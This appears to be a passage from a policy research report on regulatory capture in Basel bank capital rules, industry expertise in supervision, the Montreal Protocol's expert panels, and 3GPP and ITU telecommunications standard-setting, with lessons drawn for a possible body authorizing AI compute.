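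Goldbach also directly challenges the timing argument. He finds that groups who come late can still succeed if they raise enough alarm at home, because the Committee decides by consensus and one worried national regulator can hold up the rest. In Lall's account, small banks and developing countries came late and failed. But the small banks' regulators sat on the Committee and did not take up their cause, and most of the developing countries had no seat. Timing may therefore have mattered less than having someone on the Committee willing to object.

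The rest of the disagreement is about what capture means. Lall uses the word for rules that serve a narrow group at everyone else's expense, and a few important provisions are enough to make his case. Young objects to an "all-or-nothing" picture in which banks control the regulator. If capture comes in degrees, both can be right about Basel II, because the largest banks changed its central provision in their favor but lost many other arguments. The mixed record that Young describes does not change the findings of the impact studies, which showed capital falling even though the Committee had promised that it would not.

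### Basel III and the limits on models

The 2008 financial crisis discredited much of Basel II. Leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, took up bank capital themselves in 2008 and 2009 and ordered the Committee to write stricter rules. Lall treats this as a test of his theory, because elected leaders answer to voters and their agreements face scrutiny at home. The banks lost influence for a while, and Dallara complained that "political forces are driving the reform agenda". The details then went back to the Committee, where the large banks again lobbied first. In July 2009, months before the Committee published its proposals, the IIF demanded that any reform keep Basel II's risk-based framework. Credit unions and small American banks asked for less reliance on banks' models in April 2010, but the Committee had already decided to keep the models.

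The dispute over the minimum ratio centered on how much a higher ratio would reduce economic output. In June 2010 the IIF estimated that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut cumulative output in the eurozone, the United States and Japan by 3.1% by 2015 and eliminate more than nine million jobs. The Committee's study with the Financial Stability Board put the loss of output at 0.38% over five years. A month after that study, the Committee set the minimum for the best-quality capital, mostly shareholders' equity, at 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, up from 2%, with a further buffer of 2.5%. It gave banks until 2019 to comply in full. Three economists at the Bank of England later argued for a ratio at least twice as high.

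Lall calls this a second failure, but part of his case is out of date. He counted the leverage ratio, a minimum of capital against total assets without risk weights, as a victory for the banks because the Committee had made it non-binding until at least 2018. It became binding that year. The extra capital requirement for the largest banks, which he also expected to be non-binding, took effect too. Sébastien Commain's *When Does Finance Win* (2022) compares the first proposals with the final rules on 29 issues in Basel III, at the Committee and in the EU. It finds that the banks won important concessions but also faced demanding new requirements that they had strongly opposed. Organized lobbying by many groups helped win those concessions, but so did circumstances the banks did not control.

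The Committee next proposed an output floor to limit the effect of internal models. The floor stops a bank's risk-weighted total from falling too far below the figure the standardised approach would produce. In the final stage of the negotiations, banks found receptive policymakers from Europe to Japan, according to Treasury & Risk's *Banks Gain Ground in Effort to Blunt Basel Revamp* (2016). One was Andreas Dombret, head of supervision at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. He had called output floors "a reasonable approach" in October 2015, but in November 2016 he listed not introducing one among Germany's essential aims.

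Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, use Dombret's reversal as an example of a wider pattern. They collected the positions that regulators from five countries took in the Committee's negotiations over Basel II and Basel III, largely from leaks reported by the trade journal Risk.net, and compared them with banks' public positions. A regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a rule if the country's largest banks opposed it. Smaller banks' views made no difference, even where those banks together held more of the market. The pattern was strongest among regulators who had worked for large banks. The Committee diluted, delayed or dropped 11 of 30 issues.

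This evidence complicates both earlier accounts. Lall describes one international group of banks capturing one committee, while Haselmann and colleagues find regulators each defending their own country's large banks. A rule was most likely to weaken when it would hurt some countries' large banks more than others', because each regulator could refuse consent. The study does not establish why regulators take their banks' side. Protecting a large bank may be part of a supervisor's job, and some regulators may have come to see risk as bankers do. The finding about smaller banks counts against the first explanation, though, because a regulator concerned with national stability should care about smaller banks where they hold most of the market.

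The Basel Committee adopted the output floor anyway, in December 2017. It had consulted on a range of 60% to 90% and settled on 72.5%. It also stopped banks from using their own loss estimates for loans to other banks and to large companies. Banks still estimate default probabilities, but the Committee now requires them to use at least 0.05% for every borrower except governments.

That minimum has no effect in the worked example, where both estimates are well above it, but the output floor has a much larger effect. If a bank held only loans like the one in the example, and the standardised approach gave them a weight of 100%, the floor would require capital of at least 72.5% of 8%, or 5.8% of the loans. Cutting the reported probability from 1% to 0.5% would then lower the requirement only from 5.86% to 5.80%, so the bank would lose almost all of the saving it would have made without the floor.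 Basel II also had floors, but the text published by the Bank for International Settlements made them temporary, and they fell from 95% to 80% of the old requirement in three years.

Regulators partly undid a choice that Lall had described as nearly irreversible, but only after a financial crisis and sixteen years after the second draft of Basel II. Anyone designing a body to authorize AI compute might conclude that consulting widely after publishing a first draft is too late, and that the rules should set a fixed limit on how far a firm's own estimates can lower its obligations.

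### The American "Endgame"

Banks get another chance to change the Committee's rules when its members write them into national law. When the Committee published Basel II in June 2004, the IIF complained about the final text and said its effectiveness would depend "on how it is implemented in each country", according to the Risk.net article *Bank associations hit out at Basel II failings*. In the United States, regulators planned to require only the largest international banks to adopt the accord. The Global Treasurer's *The New Basel Accord and US Implementation* (2004) forecast that about twenty banks, holding two-thirds of American banking assets, would adopt it. American regulators eventually applied only some of the rules, and only to some banks, while most other countries adopted the accord quickly.

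The fight over the 2017 reforms, which American bankers call the Basel III Endgame, was much larger. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators proposed rules for banks with assets of $100 billion or more. The rules went further than the Committee had and would have ended banks' use of their own models for credit risk. The regulators estimated that the rules would raise the affected banks' requirements for best-quality capital by about 16% in total.

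Banks fought the proposal in public, with comment letters, television advertisements and warnings that mortgages and business loans would cost more. Housing groups also objected to its treatment of mortgages with small down payments, and renewable energy developers objected to its treatment of the tax deals that finance their projects. Two Federal Reserve governors, Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller, had voted against it. In September 2024 Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a revision that would raise capital requirements for the very largest banks by about 9% and exempt many smaller banks from most of the changes. The regulators never formally issued it. Barr gave up the supervisory post in early 2025, and Bowman, who succeeded him that June, promised a new proposal for early 2026. The clearest measure of what the banks' campaign won is whether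 that proposal raises or lowers the largest banks' total requirement.

Lall's theory does not explain this episode well. Early access should matter least in an open process, and the American process had a published draft, a long comment period and pressure from Congress. Yet the largest banks did better here, late and in public, than they had in the Committee's private negotiations over the same reforms. Money, allies and the threat of a lawsuit probably mattered more than friendships with the drafters. In *Bank Lobbying*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, Igan and Lambert (2019) find recent evidence on such lobbying consistent with regulatory capture that weakens support for tighter rules.

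Capture has not simply moved from Basel to Washington. National banks already had their regulators' support inside the Committee, as the leaked positions show, and American banks had obtained special treatment at home in 2004. The Endgame also fails part of the test for capture. The 2023 proposal was stricter than the international agreement, so a retreat to the agreed level would not by itself harm the public interest as the Committee defined it. A version weaker than the agreement would be better evidence of capture, though the change of administration and the dissenting governors would remain other possible causes.

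Still, banks now have more to gain from lobbying national governments than from lobbying the Committee. In 2000, they needed to convince the Committee on internal ratings. By 2017 the Committee had agreed to limit their models, and their best remaining chance was to persuade national governments to delay or weaken the limits. Success in one country helps banks in others, because no regulator wants its own banks to bear costs that their rivals escape. In January 2025 the Bank of England's regulatory arm postponed its version of the rules by a year, to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans.

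## Dependence on industry expertise and its effect on regulators' judgement

A supervisor who doubted a bank's default estimates under Basel II had to check them against the bank's own records. The bank's statisticians might understand the methods better than the supervisor did, and the supervisor might have worked in a bank. These three kinds of dependence often occur together but need different remedies. A legal power to demand records is little use to a regulator who cannot interpret them, and one who can may still give a familiar bank the benefit of the doubt.

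### Data that only the firm holds

Financial regulators need close contact with the firms they regulate to follow new products, notice risks building up and learn what effects their rules have. Pagliari (2012), in *Making Good Financial Regulation*, calls this a paradox, because the same contact exposes regulators to capture. Berman uses the term "information capture" for cases where one-sided information biases a rule in the industry's favour.

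In *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), the political scientist Nolan McCarty models an agency that can learn about its field only by monitoring a firm's efforts to regulate itself. The model predicts that as policy becomes more complex, outcomes move closer to what the firm wants. It also predicts that the firm will invest less in self-regulation when the agency's aims differ from its own, because the firm fears that the agency will use the results against it. For example, a firm may never develop a good test for a hazard if it expects the agency to impose that test at a stricter threshold. A hostile regulator can therefore end up knowing less than a friendly one.

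These predictions assume the agency has no other way to learn. An agency with its own laboratory, or with access to a rival firm's engineers, is in a stronger position. Building that capacity is hardest when an industry is booming. *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* models people of differing ability who choose between banking and regulation. Some are drawn to regulation by public spirit or the training it offers. In the model, banks attract the best regulators during financial booms, and misconduct increases.

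Another response is to make the industry easier to understand. McCarty's earlier chapter, *Complexity, capacity, and capture*, opens with reformers' proposals after the 2007 crisis to break up large banks, separate investment banking from commercial banking, and limit the products banks could sell. His model suggests a further argument for such measures, since a regulator needs less information to enforce a ban on a product than to judge whether a bank is using it safely.

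### Arguments that a regulator cannot follow

A regulator may have all of a firm's data and still be unable to tell whether the firm's reasoning is sound. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) models this situation. A bank is either good or bad, and only the bank knows which. The regulator wants to tighten the rules only for bad banks, and the bank can present one argument against tighter rules.

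Balls in an urn represent the possible arguments about whether a bank is safe. Green balls are evidence that it is, and red balls are evidence that it is not. In the worked example, 80% of a good bank's balls are green, compared with 20% of a bad bank's. The bank pays for each draw, puts back the red balls and shows the regulator a green one. Even a bad bank will find a green ball if it keeps drawing, so a green ball alone is weak evidence that a bank is safe.

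The regulator therefore accepts only complex arguments. Each ball has a complexity between 0 and 1, and a bank can use only those up to its own level of sophistication, S. If the regulator rejects every argument simpler than k, banks have fewer usable balls and must search longer. This deters bad banks more than good ones. The share of banks that search until they find an acceptable argument is:

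1 − e^(−p(S − k)κ/χ)

Here p is the share of the bank's balls that are green, κ is what the bank gains by avoiding tighter rules, and χ is the average cost of a draw. In the example, S is 0.7, κ/χ is 20, half of all banks are good, and the regulator leaves a bank alone only if it is at least 60% likely to be good. If the regulator accepted every argument, nearly all good banks and 94% of bad ones would produce one, so a bank with an argument would be only 52% likely to be good. When k is 0.432, 99% of good banks and 66% of bad ones produce an acceptable argument, so a bank with one is 60% likely to be good, just enough for the regulator to leave it alone.

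Hakenes and Schnabel then suppose that some regulators, unlike those considered so far, can follow arguments only up to a complexity of 0.5. If those regulators can admit this freely, they ask for simpler arguments and their decisions are just as good. But if the admission would damage their reputation and future pay, they accept whatever they think an expert colleague would accept. A bank that draws a red ball with a complexity between 0.5 and 0.7 can then present it as if it were green. The bank loses nothing by bluffing, because an expert regulator who saw through it would tighten the rules, which would also have happened if the bank had presented nothing.

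In the model, regulators' decisions get worse as banks become more sophisticated. Among the banks that a less expert regulator leaves alone, the share of good ones falls from 60% towards 50%, the share the regulator would have reached by ignoring the banks' arguments. This happens even if regulators are on average no less able than bankers, as long as some are less able and the bank cannot tell which.

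Hakenes and Schnabel offer no data, and their result assumes that nobody else examines the argument. A competitor with a reason to expose a false argument would make the bluff much riskier, as would a second reviewer with no reputation at stake. Hakenes and Schnabel suggest simpler rules, such as capital requirements without risk weights. They also suggest narrowing the gap in skill and pay between regulators and bankers, and protecting regulators from career pressure.

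They leave social ties and job offers out of the model, though in practice these are hard to separate from expertise. They quote the Icelandic economist Gylfi Zoega, who describes two lawyers from a regulator arriving at a bank to find nineteen lawyers waiting for them. If the two argue really well, Zoega says, the bank offers them a job.

### Regulators who share the industry's outlook

Cognitive capture can happen even when regulators have good data and understand the industry's arguments. Engstrom describes it as the "creeping colonization of ideas", and some writers call it cultural capture. James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) gives the fullest account of how it happens. Kwak assumes that regulators, like other people, do not form their beliefs only by weighing evidence or calculating their own interests. He predicts that they will be more likely to adopt a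 position if it comes from people they see as part of their own group, as having higher status, or as belonging to their social circle.

Kwak supports each claim with experiments or observations from outside regulation. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned them at random. In a bargaining game, players offered more money to people the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. Supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the speed of the cashiers who sat behind and could watch them, but only if they often worked the same shifts.

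Kwak argues that all three forces favoured banks before the 2008 crisis. Finance was rich and glamorous, and Nobel laureates backed its theories. People often worked as both regulators and lobbyists over the course of their careers. He recounts that when staff of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a bank, an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's own regulator.

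Kwak expects these pressures to matter most when regulators and industry representatives are alike and know each other socially, when the industry has high status and a social purpose that regulators admire, and when the issues are technical and it is unclear who benefits. A body authorizing AI compute would probably meet most of these conditions. Environmental regulators are a partial contrast, because people who join an environmental agency often already want to protect the environment from industry.

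The theory of cultural capture is difficult to test, as Kwak (2016) fully concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, because regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient cause. Academic finance seemed to support deregulation, and several presidents appointed officials who already favoured it. Regulators may also simply have found the banks' case persuasive. Kwak accepts that cultural capture need not meet the strict definition of capture.

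Outside expert criticism does not necessarily help. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalization was making the system less stable. The Federal Reserve's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticized him, and policy did not change.

### What surveys and career records show

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. According to ProMarket, he reported a culture in which many people thought supervisors were too deferential to banks and too slow to follow up on problems. No supervisors seemed to be acting for material gain. This supports Kwak's account, but the evidence is the staff's opinions of their workplace.

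In *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) tried to measure how strongly supervisors identify with the financial sector. They sent an anonymous survey to all supervisory staff at the Dutch central bank, where they both worked, and at the Dutch financial conduct authority, and analysed 254 responses. Supervisors rated statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult" on a seven-point scale. They also rated how strongly they identified with being a supervisor and how they thought their boss would judge their work.

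Supervisors who had spent longer in the financial sector identified with it more. Each additional standard deviation of time there, about six years, was associated with identification 0.18 standard deviations higher. Each additional standard deviation of identification was in turn associated with self-reported performance 0.17 standard deviations lower, after controlling for professional identity and other factors. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of time in the sector on performance of only about −0.03 standard deviations. The effect was larger, at −0.07, among people who identified weakly with being a supervisor, and indistinguishable from zero among those who identified strongly.

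These results are weak evidence that industry experience damages supervision. Without the statistical adjustments, the correlation between identification and performance was only −0.05. The survey did not measure leniency, and supervisors captured in Kwak's sense might well consider their own work excellent. The evidence linking past employment to present loyalty is more convincing, because people can report their years in a job fairly accurately.

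Veltrop and de Haan doubt that cooling-off periods or staff rotation would help, because identification with the industry does not fade after people leave it. But their data give some support to rotation, since supervisors with longer service identified slightly more with the financial sector. They recommend strengthening professional identity through training and professional associations. This would cost little, but their survey cannot show whether it would change supervisors' decisions.

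Comparing regulators' careers with their decisions gives more direct evidence of behaviour. Veltrop and de Haan cite Jeffrey Cohen's study of the US Federal Communications Commission from 1955 to 1974, in which commissioners who had worked in the industry supported its interests more often than other commissioners. In the Basel negotiations, the regulators most likely to side with their country's large banks had previously worked for such banks. However, people who join a regulator from industry may already hold the industry's views, so neither finding shows that the earlier job caused the later decisions.

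Other evidence supports letting people move between banks and regulators. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* describes a study of 35,000 online résumés covering 25 years of careers at American bank regulators. The researchers found that more regulators left for banks when enforcement was intense, which suggests that banks wanted people who knew the rules. If regulators went easy on banks to win jobs there, strict enforcement should have reduced their chances of being hired. Banning such moves would also have drawbacks. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, note that regulators may accept lower pay because they expect to earn more later, and they argue for conditional limits on later employment instead of a ban.

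The cleanest comparison comes from some American banks that alternate between federal and state supervisors on a timetable fixed by law. Chicago Booth's *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* reports that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Since the banks and the rules were the same, the difference must come from the supervisors. But state and federal supervisors may differ in their resources and their concern for local lending, as well as in their ties to bankers, so the comparison does not isolate cognitive capture.

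The International Accounting Standards Board, a private body in London, raises similar concerns. More than 140 jurisdictions require most listed companies to follow its accounting standards. Many of its members and staff have come from audit firms and from companies that publish accounts, and the largest audit firms have long helped to fund it. This gives the industry access to the board but does not show that the industry influences its standards. Abigail Allen and Karthik Ramanna studied influence at the board's American counterpart by comparing members' backgrounds with the standards they proposed. They found that members who had worked in financial services were more likely to propose standards that made accounts more relevant to investors but less reliable, partly because these members favoured valuing assets at current market prices. That could reflect loyalty to the industry or a sincere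 professional view, and the result may not apply to the London board.

### Industry experts under the Montreal Protocol

A body that excluded industry experts would avoid some of these problems, but it might write rules that were unworkable or needlessly weak. The strongest example of the value of including them is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its member governments rely on a technical panel, with committees for uses such as refrigeration, foams and fire-fighting, to advise them on where industry can replace the chemicals and how soon. Many of the experts have come from companies that made or used them.

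The original treaty required rich countries only to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main group of these chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. The panel's first assessment, in 1989, found that much deeper cuts were feasible. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Worsening scientific findings about the ozone layer also pushed them to act, but a government is more likely to bring a deadline forward when engineers from the affected industries say it can be met.

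These experts had different incentives from the banks that lobbied the Basel Committee. Governments had already decided to cut the chemicals, so companies that used them needed replacements and could learn what worked from the other experts. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, considers these private benefits central to the panels' success. Some chemical companies also had substitutes to sell and would sell more of them if the old products disappeared sooner. With both sellers and users of alternatives on the committees, a company that claimed no substitute existed risked being contradicted by someone who had one, which cannot happen in Hakenes and Schnabel's model.

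These incentives did not always serve the public. Hydrofluorocarbons, which chemical companies sold as substitutes, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut them too. Progress was also slower with methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, because many farmers thought the alternatives were worse or more expensive. Rich countries were due to stop using it in 2005, but exemptions for uses such as Californian strawberry growing continued for about a decade. The treaty and the system of expert committees were the same, but most users of methyl bromide wanted a delay.

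A body authorizing AI compute could therefore ask, for each expert it appoints, whether the expert's employer would gain or lose if a stricter rule were found workable. A company that sells secure hardware for authorizing chips would probably gain, though it might exaggerate how well its product works. An AI company that wants to train larger models would be in much the same position as the strawberry growers. Regulators already depend on AI companies for much of the evidence about their models, and the company that knows most about a model is often the one that would lose most from a strict finding.

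## Firms and governments in 3GPP and ITU telecommunications standards

The Montreal Protocol's experts advised governments, which made the decisions. Companies hold the votes and make most of the decisions in 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks, while governments vote at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. American and European officials have accused China of using its companies to win standards for the state, so the two bodies allow a comparison of a state's influence through its firms with its influence through its own vote.

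### How 3GPP decides

3GPP is an agreement between seven standards organizations, two from Japan and one each from Europe, the United States, China, South Korea and India. To become a member, a company joins one of these organizations and then registers with 3GPP. A new piece of work needs the support of at least four members. Companies then send papers to a working group that handles one part of the network. Delegates debate the papers and combine many of them into joint proposals, which list the companies in favour.

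In its current working procedures, 3GPP (2026) defines consensus as the absence of sustained opposition from "any important part of the concerned interest", so a group can reach it without being unanimous. If a group fails to reach consensus, its chair may call a vote. A proposal passes with 71% of the votes cast, not counting abstentions.

The chair of a 3GPP group decides whether to hold a vote and which of two rival options members vote on first. The chair can also declare a "working agreement" when a clear majority supports a plan and a small minority keeps objecting. Work then continues on the majority's plan, but any member can force a vote at a later meeting, and the group must undo the changes if fewer than 71% support them. Chairs must be impartial, but each needs a letter of support from the company he or she represents. Between 2013 and 2025, successive chairs of 3GPP's radio group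 worked for Qualcomm, Nokia and then Qualcomm again.

3GPP rarely holds formal votes on technical questions. Its *Elections and Technical Votes* lists 17 between March 2021 and May 2025, compared with more than a hundred elections for chairs and vice chairs. Contested elections use a secret ballot, so outsiders cannot check whether companies from one country voted together. Some elections have only one candidate. In one round in Shenzhen, the radio group's leaders won a second term unopposed, according to Communications Today's *3GPP Elects Plenary Leadership For The Next 2 Years*.

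A large company can hold several memberships through its subsidiaries. Since February 2024, one corporate group can cast at most 16 votes in a ballot, and at most eight through any one of the seven organizations. Two groups voting at the limit could still block a proposal in a ballot of 100 votes, where 30 votes against are enough to defeat it. Companies count as one group only if they share consolidated accounts, so China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom count separately, although the Chinese state controls all three.

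In February 2025, 3GPP also limited how many of a working group's three leaders can come from the same home region. At most two can, and for no more than four years in a row, unless there are no other candidates.

### Why a place in the standard pays

A company that owns a patent on a method in the standard can charge every phone maker, because nobody can build a compatible phone without using that method. 3GPP asks members to declare these standard-essential patents early, and the regional organizations encourage owners to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

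The royalties can be large. Qualcomm's published rate for a phone that uses both 5G and older networks is 3.25% of the first $400 of its price, or at most $13. Huawei announced in 2021 that it would charge no more than $2.50 per 5G phone. Large phone makers often negotiate lower payments, but people buy more than a billion smartphones a year, so even one dollar per phone would bring in over a billion dollars annually.

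Counts of patents and papers are the usual evidence of who dominates 3GPP. In a count published in January 2020 by IPlytics, a patent data company, Huawei had declared about 3,100 families of related patents to 5G, Samsung 2,800, ZTE 2,600, LG 2,300, Nokia 2,100, Ericsson 1,500 and Qualcomm 1,300. Huawei had also submitted the most technical papers, ahead of Ericsson and Nokia.

Neither patent counts nor paper counts measure influence. Companies declare their own patents, and 3GPP does not check whether they are essential. Qualcomm ranks last of these seven companies by declared patents, yet it earns the most from licensing. Paper counts are an equally poor measure. Ericsson submitted more than 60 of 229 consecutive papers on 3GPP's list for a 2016 meeting in Lisbon, and at least five of Ericsson's had the same title as another.

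### The error-correcting codes for 5G

Radio signals pick up errors on the way, so transmitters use an error-correcting code, which adds extra bits that let the receiver find and correct the errors. 4G phones used turbo codes for data. In 2016 the working group that designs the radio signal had to choose among turbo codes, low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes and polar codes for 5G.

LDPC codes date from the 1960s. ABI Research, a market research firm, notes that their basic patents have expired and that no company dominates the later ones. The Turkish professor Erdal Arıkan published polar codes in 2008, and Huawei saw their potential in 2010, according to Clarke's *Huawei honours Turkish professor for 5G polar codes*.

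Polar codes work by turning equally unreliable channels into good and bad ones. If a channel loses half the bits sent through it, combining two uses of it produces one channel that loses 75% and another that loses 25%. Repeating the step produces four channels, which lose about 94%, 56%, 44% and 6%. After many repetitions, most channels are either nearly perfect or nearly useless. The sender puts the data on the good channels and fills the rest with fixed bits that the receiver already knows.

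At a meeting in Gothenburg in August 2016, Qualcomm, Samsung, Nokia and Intel were among the companies that backed LDPC codes. Ericsson, LG and Orange wanted to keep turbo codes for slower connections. Huawei backed polar codes, with support from China Mobile, China Unicom, Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone. The group agreed to choose a code for data at its October meeting in Lisbon and, according to AccelerComm's *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), to agree on the observations behind the choice.

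Those observations were hard to agree on because companies' own tests tended to favour the codes they backed. Qualcomm, Nokia and Intel reported that LDPC decoders were easier to build well than polar ones. Huawei's side reported that LDPC codes needed up to one decibel (about a quarter) more signal power than polar codes on short messages. Two days before the Lisbon meeting, Huawei (2016) announced a "new breakthrough" with polar codes in a field trial. It had tested the technology earlier that year through a 5G promotion group set up by Chinese ministries.

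In Lisbon, 33 companies and institutes, including Huawei, proposed LDPC codes for long blocks of data and polar codes for short ones. Another 29 wanted LDPC codes for all data. Ericsson, LG, Orange and five others wanted LDPC and turbo codes. Their proposal, AccelerComm's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), warned of "significant risk" in polar codes, which no company had yet put into a commercial product. At about three in the morning, the group accepted LDPC codes for long blocks and postponed the choice for short blocks until the next meeting.

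At that meeting, held in Reno, Nevada, in November, the group chose LDPC codes for all user data and polar codes for control messages, the short signals that tell a phone when and how to transmit. Qualcomm, Samsung and Nokia had won the larger part, but every 5G phone would also have to use the polar codes Huawei had promoted. Ericsson and Nokia had wanted to keep 4G's code for control messages, but the group rejected that option.

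Companies bargained hard over this result, but it is difficult to show that it harmed the public. LDPC decoders suit large amounts of data because they can work largely in parallel, and polar codes did well in tests on short messages. 4G had also used one code for data and another for control. Huawei did not gain a monopoly either. *Samsung Licenses 5G Polar Coding Technology Developed by UC San Diego Engineers* (Kane, 2018) describes Samsung's licence for a university's polar coding patent that was essential to the standard.

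LDPC and polar codes, which were chosen for 5G, are also the starting point for the 6G study, according to 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026). Turbo codes are not included. ZTE is moderating the discussion, a job it shared with Apple in October 2025.

### Do Chinese companies vote as a bloc?

In May 2018 the Lisbon meeting became a scandal in China. People online accused Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker that also owns the phone company Motorola Mobility, of betraying Huawei by supporting LDPC codes. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, published an open letter calling on staff to defend the company's honour.

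China Policy's *global 5G standards* summarizes Lenovo vice president Huang Ying's reply. She said that many other Chinese companies had also supported LDPC codes in Gothenburg and Lisbon, and that Lenovo had supported polar codes in Reno after talks with Huawei. Huawei publicly thanked Lenovo for its support. Huang was right about Gothenburg, where ZTE, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo had backed LDPC codes. By Lisbon all four had joined Huawei's proposal, leaving Lenovo and its subsidiary nearly alone among Chinese companies.

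Lenovo's support would not have changed the result. Five Indian organizations signed both Huawei's proposal and the one for LDPC codes alone, so the two lists contain 57 different names. If Lenovo and Motorola had switched sides and all five Indian organizations had voted with Huawei, Huawei's side would have had 35 of 57 votes, or 61%. That is well short of the 71% needed, even without counting the supporters of turbo codes.

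The Lisbon lists also allow a rough test of the wider claim that Chinese companies act as a bloc for their state. The table counts each subsidiary under its owner's home country. A few organizations signed two proposals and appear twice.

| Home of company or institute | LDPC only | LDPC and turbo | LDPC and polar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| United States | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 6 | 2 | 0 |
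| Europe | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Elsewhere | 10 | 2 | 13 |

Eighteen of the 20 Chinese organizations signed Huawei's proposal. Six had backed only LDPC codes two months earlier, and ZTE's analysis for the Lisbon meeting still rated LDPC decoders above polar ones. Commercial interest does not easily explain why Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo switched, since they bought many of their chips from Qualcomm. This looks like coordination, which either Huawei or the Chinese government could have organized.

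By the same measure, though, American companies also look like a bloc, with nine out of ten on Qualcomm's side. No Korean organization backed Huawei's proposal, and the six that backed LDPC codes alone included ETRI, a government-funded research institute. Companies from one country often buy from one another and hold patents in the same technologies, so they can agree without being told to by their government. European companies had more varied interests and divided three ways.

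Other details weaken the case for state direction. Seven of the 18 Chinese names were Huawei, ZTE or companies they owned at least in part, so the list represents fewer than 18 independent decisions. InterDigital, an American company, and MediaTek, a Taiwanese one, also moved from LDPC codes alone to Huawei's proposal. Bell, Telus, Deutsche Telekom and Etisalat, which bought network equipment from Huawei, also signed the proposal. On other questions at the same meeting, Huawei made a joint proposal with Ericsson and Qualcomm, and ZTE made one with Ericsson, Qualcomm and Nokia.

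For *The 'China' Question in Mobile Internet Standard-Making* (2021), Riccardo Nanni interviewed people who work on mobile and internet standards and found that Chinese companies had gained influence largely by working within the existing industry-led process. That fits most of the evidence from Lisbon, but evidence from 2016 may understate the pressure on Chinese companies today. Since the public backlash against Lenovo, a Chinese company that opposes Huawei has to consider how people at home will react. Local governments in China have also paid subsidies to companies that get international standards adopted.

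Western governments intervene as well. The United States restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, and some American engineers then hesitated to discuss technology in meetings that Huawei attended. The Commerce Department changed its rules in 2020 so that they could take part. In 2022 the EU decided that only European national standards bodies could make the main decisions on standards that the European Commission requests. One aim was to limit the power of foreign companies in ETSI, the European partner in 3GPP.

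### Surveillance standards at the ITU

Each ITU member state has one vote, however many companies it has. More than 1,000 companies, universities and other organizations are also members and can propose technical standards, called recommendations, in the ITU's study groups.

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. According to the newspaper, governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. A standard that matched Chinese products could therefore help Chinese companies sell in those regions.

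These companies probably had more influence over the text than Huawei had at 3GPP, because they faced less competition. Companies from other countries did much of their biometrics work elsewhere, such as at the International Organization for Standardization. Human rights groups worried about surveillance, but most were not ITU members and could not see many of its drafts.

It is less clear whether the standards changed what governments bought. Chinese cameras are cheap, and some governments buy them with Chinese loans, so a city might have chosen them without an ITU standard. There is evidence of influence over the standards themselves, but little evidence of how far that influence affected the spread of surveillance.

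### How "New IP" failed

In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry proposed that the ITU start work on "New IP", a replacement for the Internet Protocol, which gives devices addresses and carries data between networks. They argued that the existing protocol could not guarantee the short delays that future uses such as holograms would need. Critics feared that the new design would give governments and network operators more control over users. The Financial Times reported in March 2020 that one feature would have let a network cut off traffic to or from a particular address.

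The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body of engineers that maintains the existing protocol, objected that month. It told the ITU that a replacement could break the internet into separate networks, and that it saw no evidence that existing protocols could not evolve to meet these needs. The organization that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East also objected, as did the American, British and Swedish governments. Because study groups work by consensus, this opposition was enough to block New IP, and by the end of 2020 the groups responsible had declined to begin work on it. Huawei later promoted some similar ideas under other names.

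The Chinese government openly backed Huawei's New IP proposal, and a Chinese engineer, Houlin Zhao, was the ITU's secretary-general at the time, but the ITU did not adopt it. The IETF opposed New IP, and it had the expertise to answer Huawei's technical claims and a strong interest in doing so. The facial recognition proposals had no comparable opponent. A body that authorized AI compute might also lack one if no other organization had the knowledge and standing to challenge its technical decisions.

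### The ITU elections and the decisions on AI

The ITU elected Zhao's successor in Bucharest in September 2022. The American candidate, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, had worked at the ITU for decades. Her opponent, Rashid Ismailov, was a former Russian deputy minister who had also worked for Huawei. Many people presented the election as a choice between an open internet and one under state control. Bogdan-Martin won by 139 votes to 25. But Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier, so the result is a poor measure of governments' views on standards.

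On 12 November 2026, at the next conference in Doha, Bogdan-Martin won a second term with 164 of the 173 votes cast, according to Business News This Week (2026). She stood unopposed, so the larger majority does not show that American influence had grown. China and the United States each won seats on the Council, which governs the ITU between conferences, and on the board that applies its radio rules. *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (Business News This Week, 2026) does not list Russia among the five Council members for its region.

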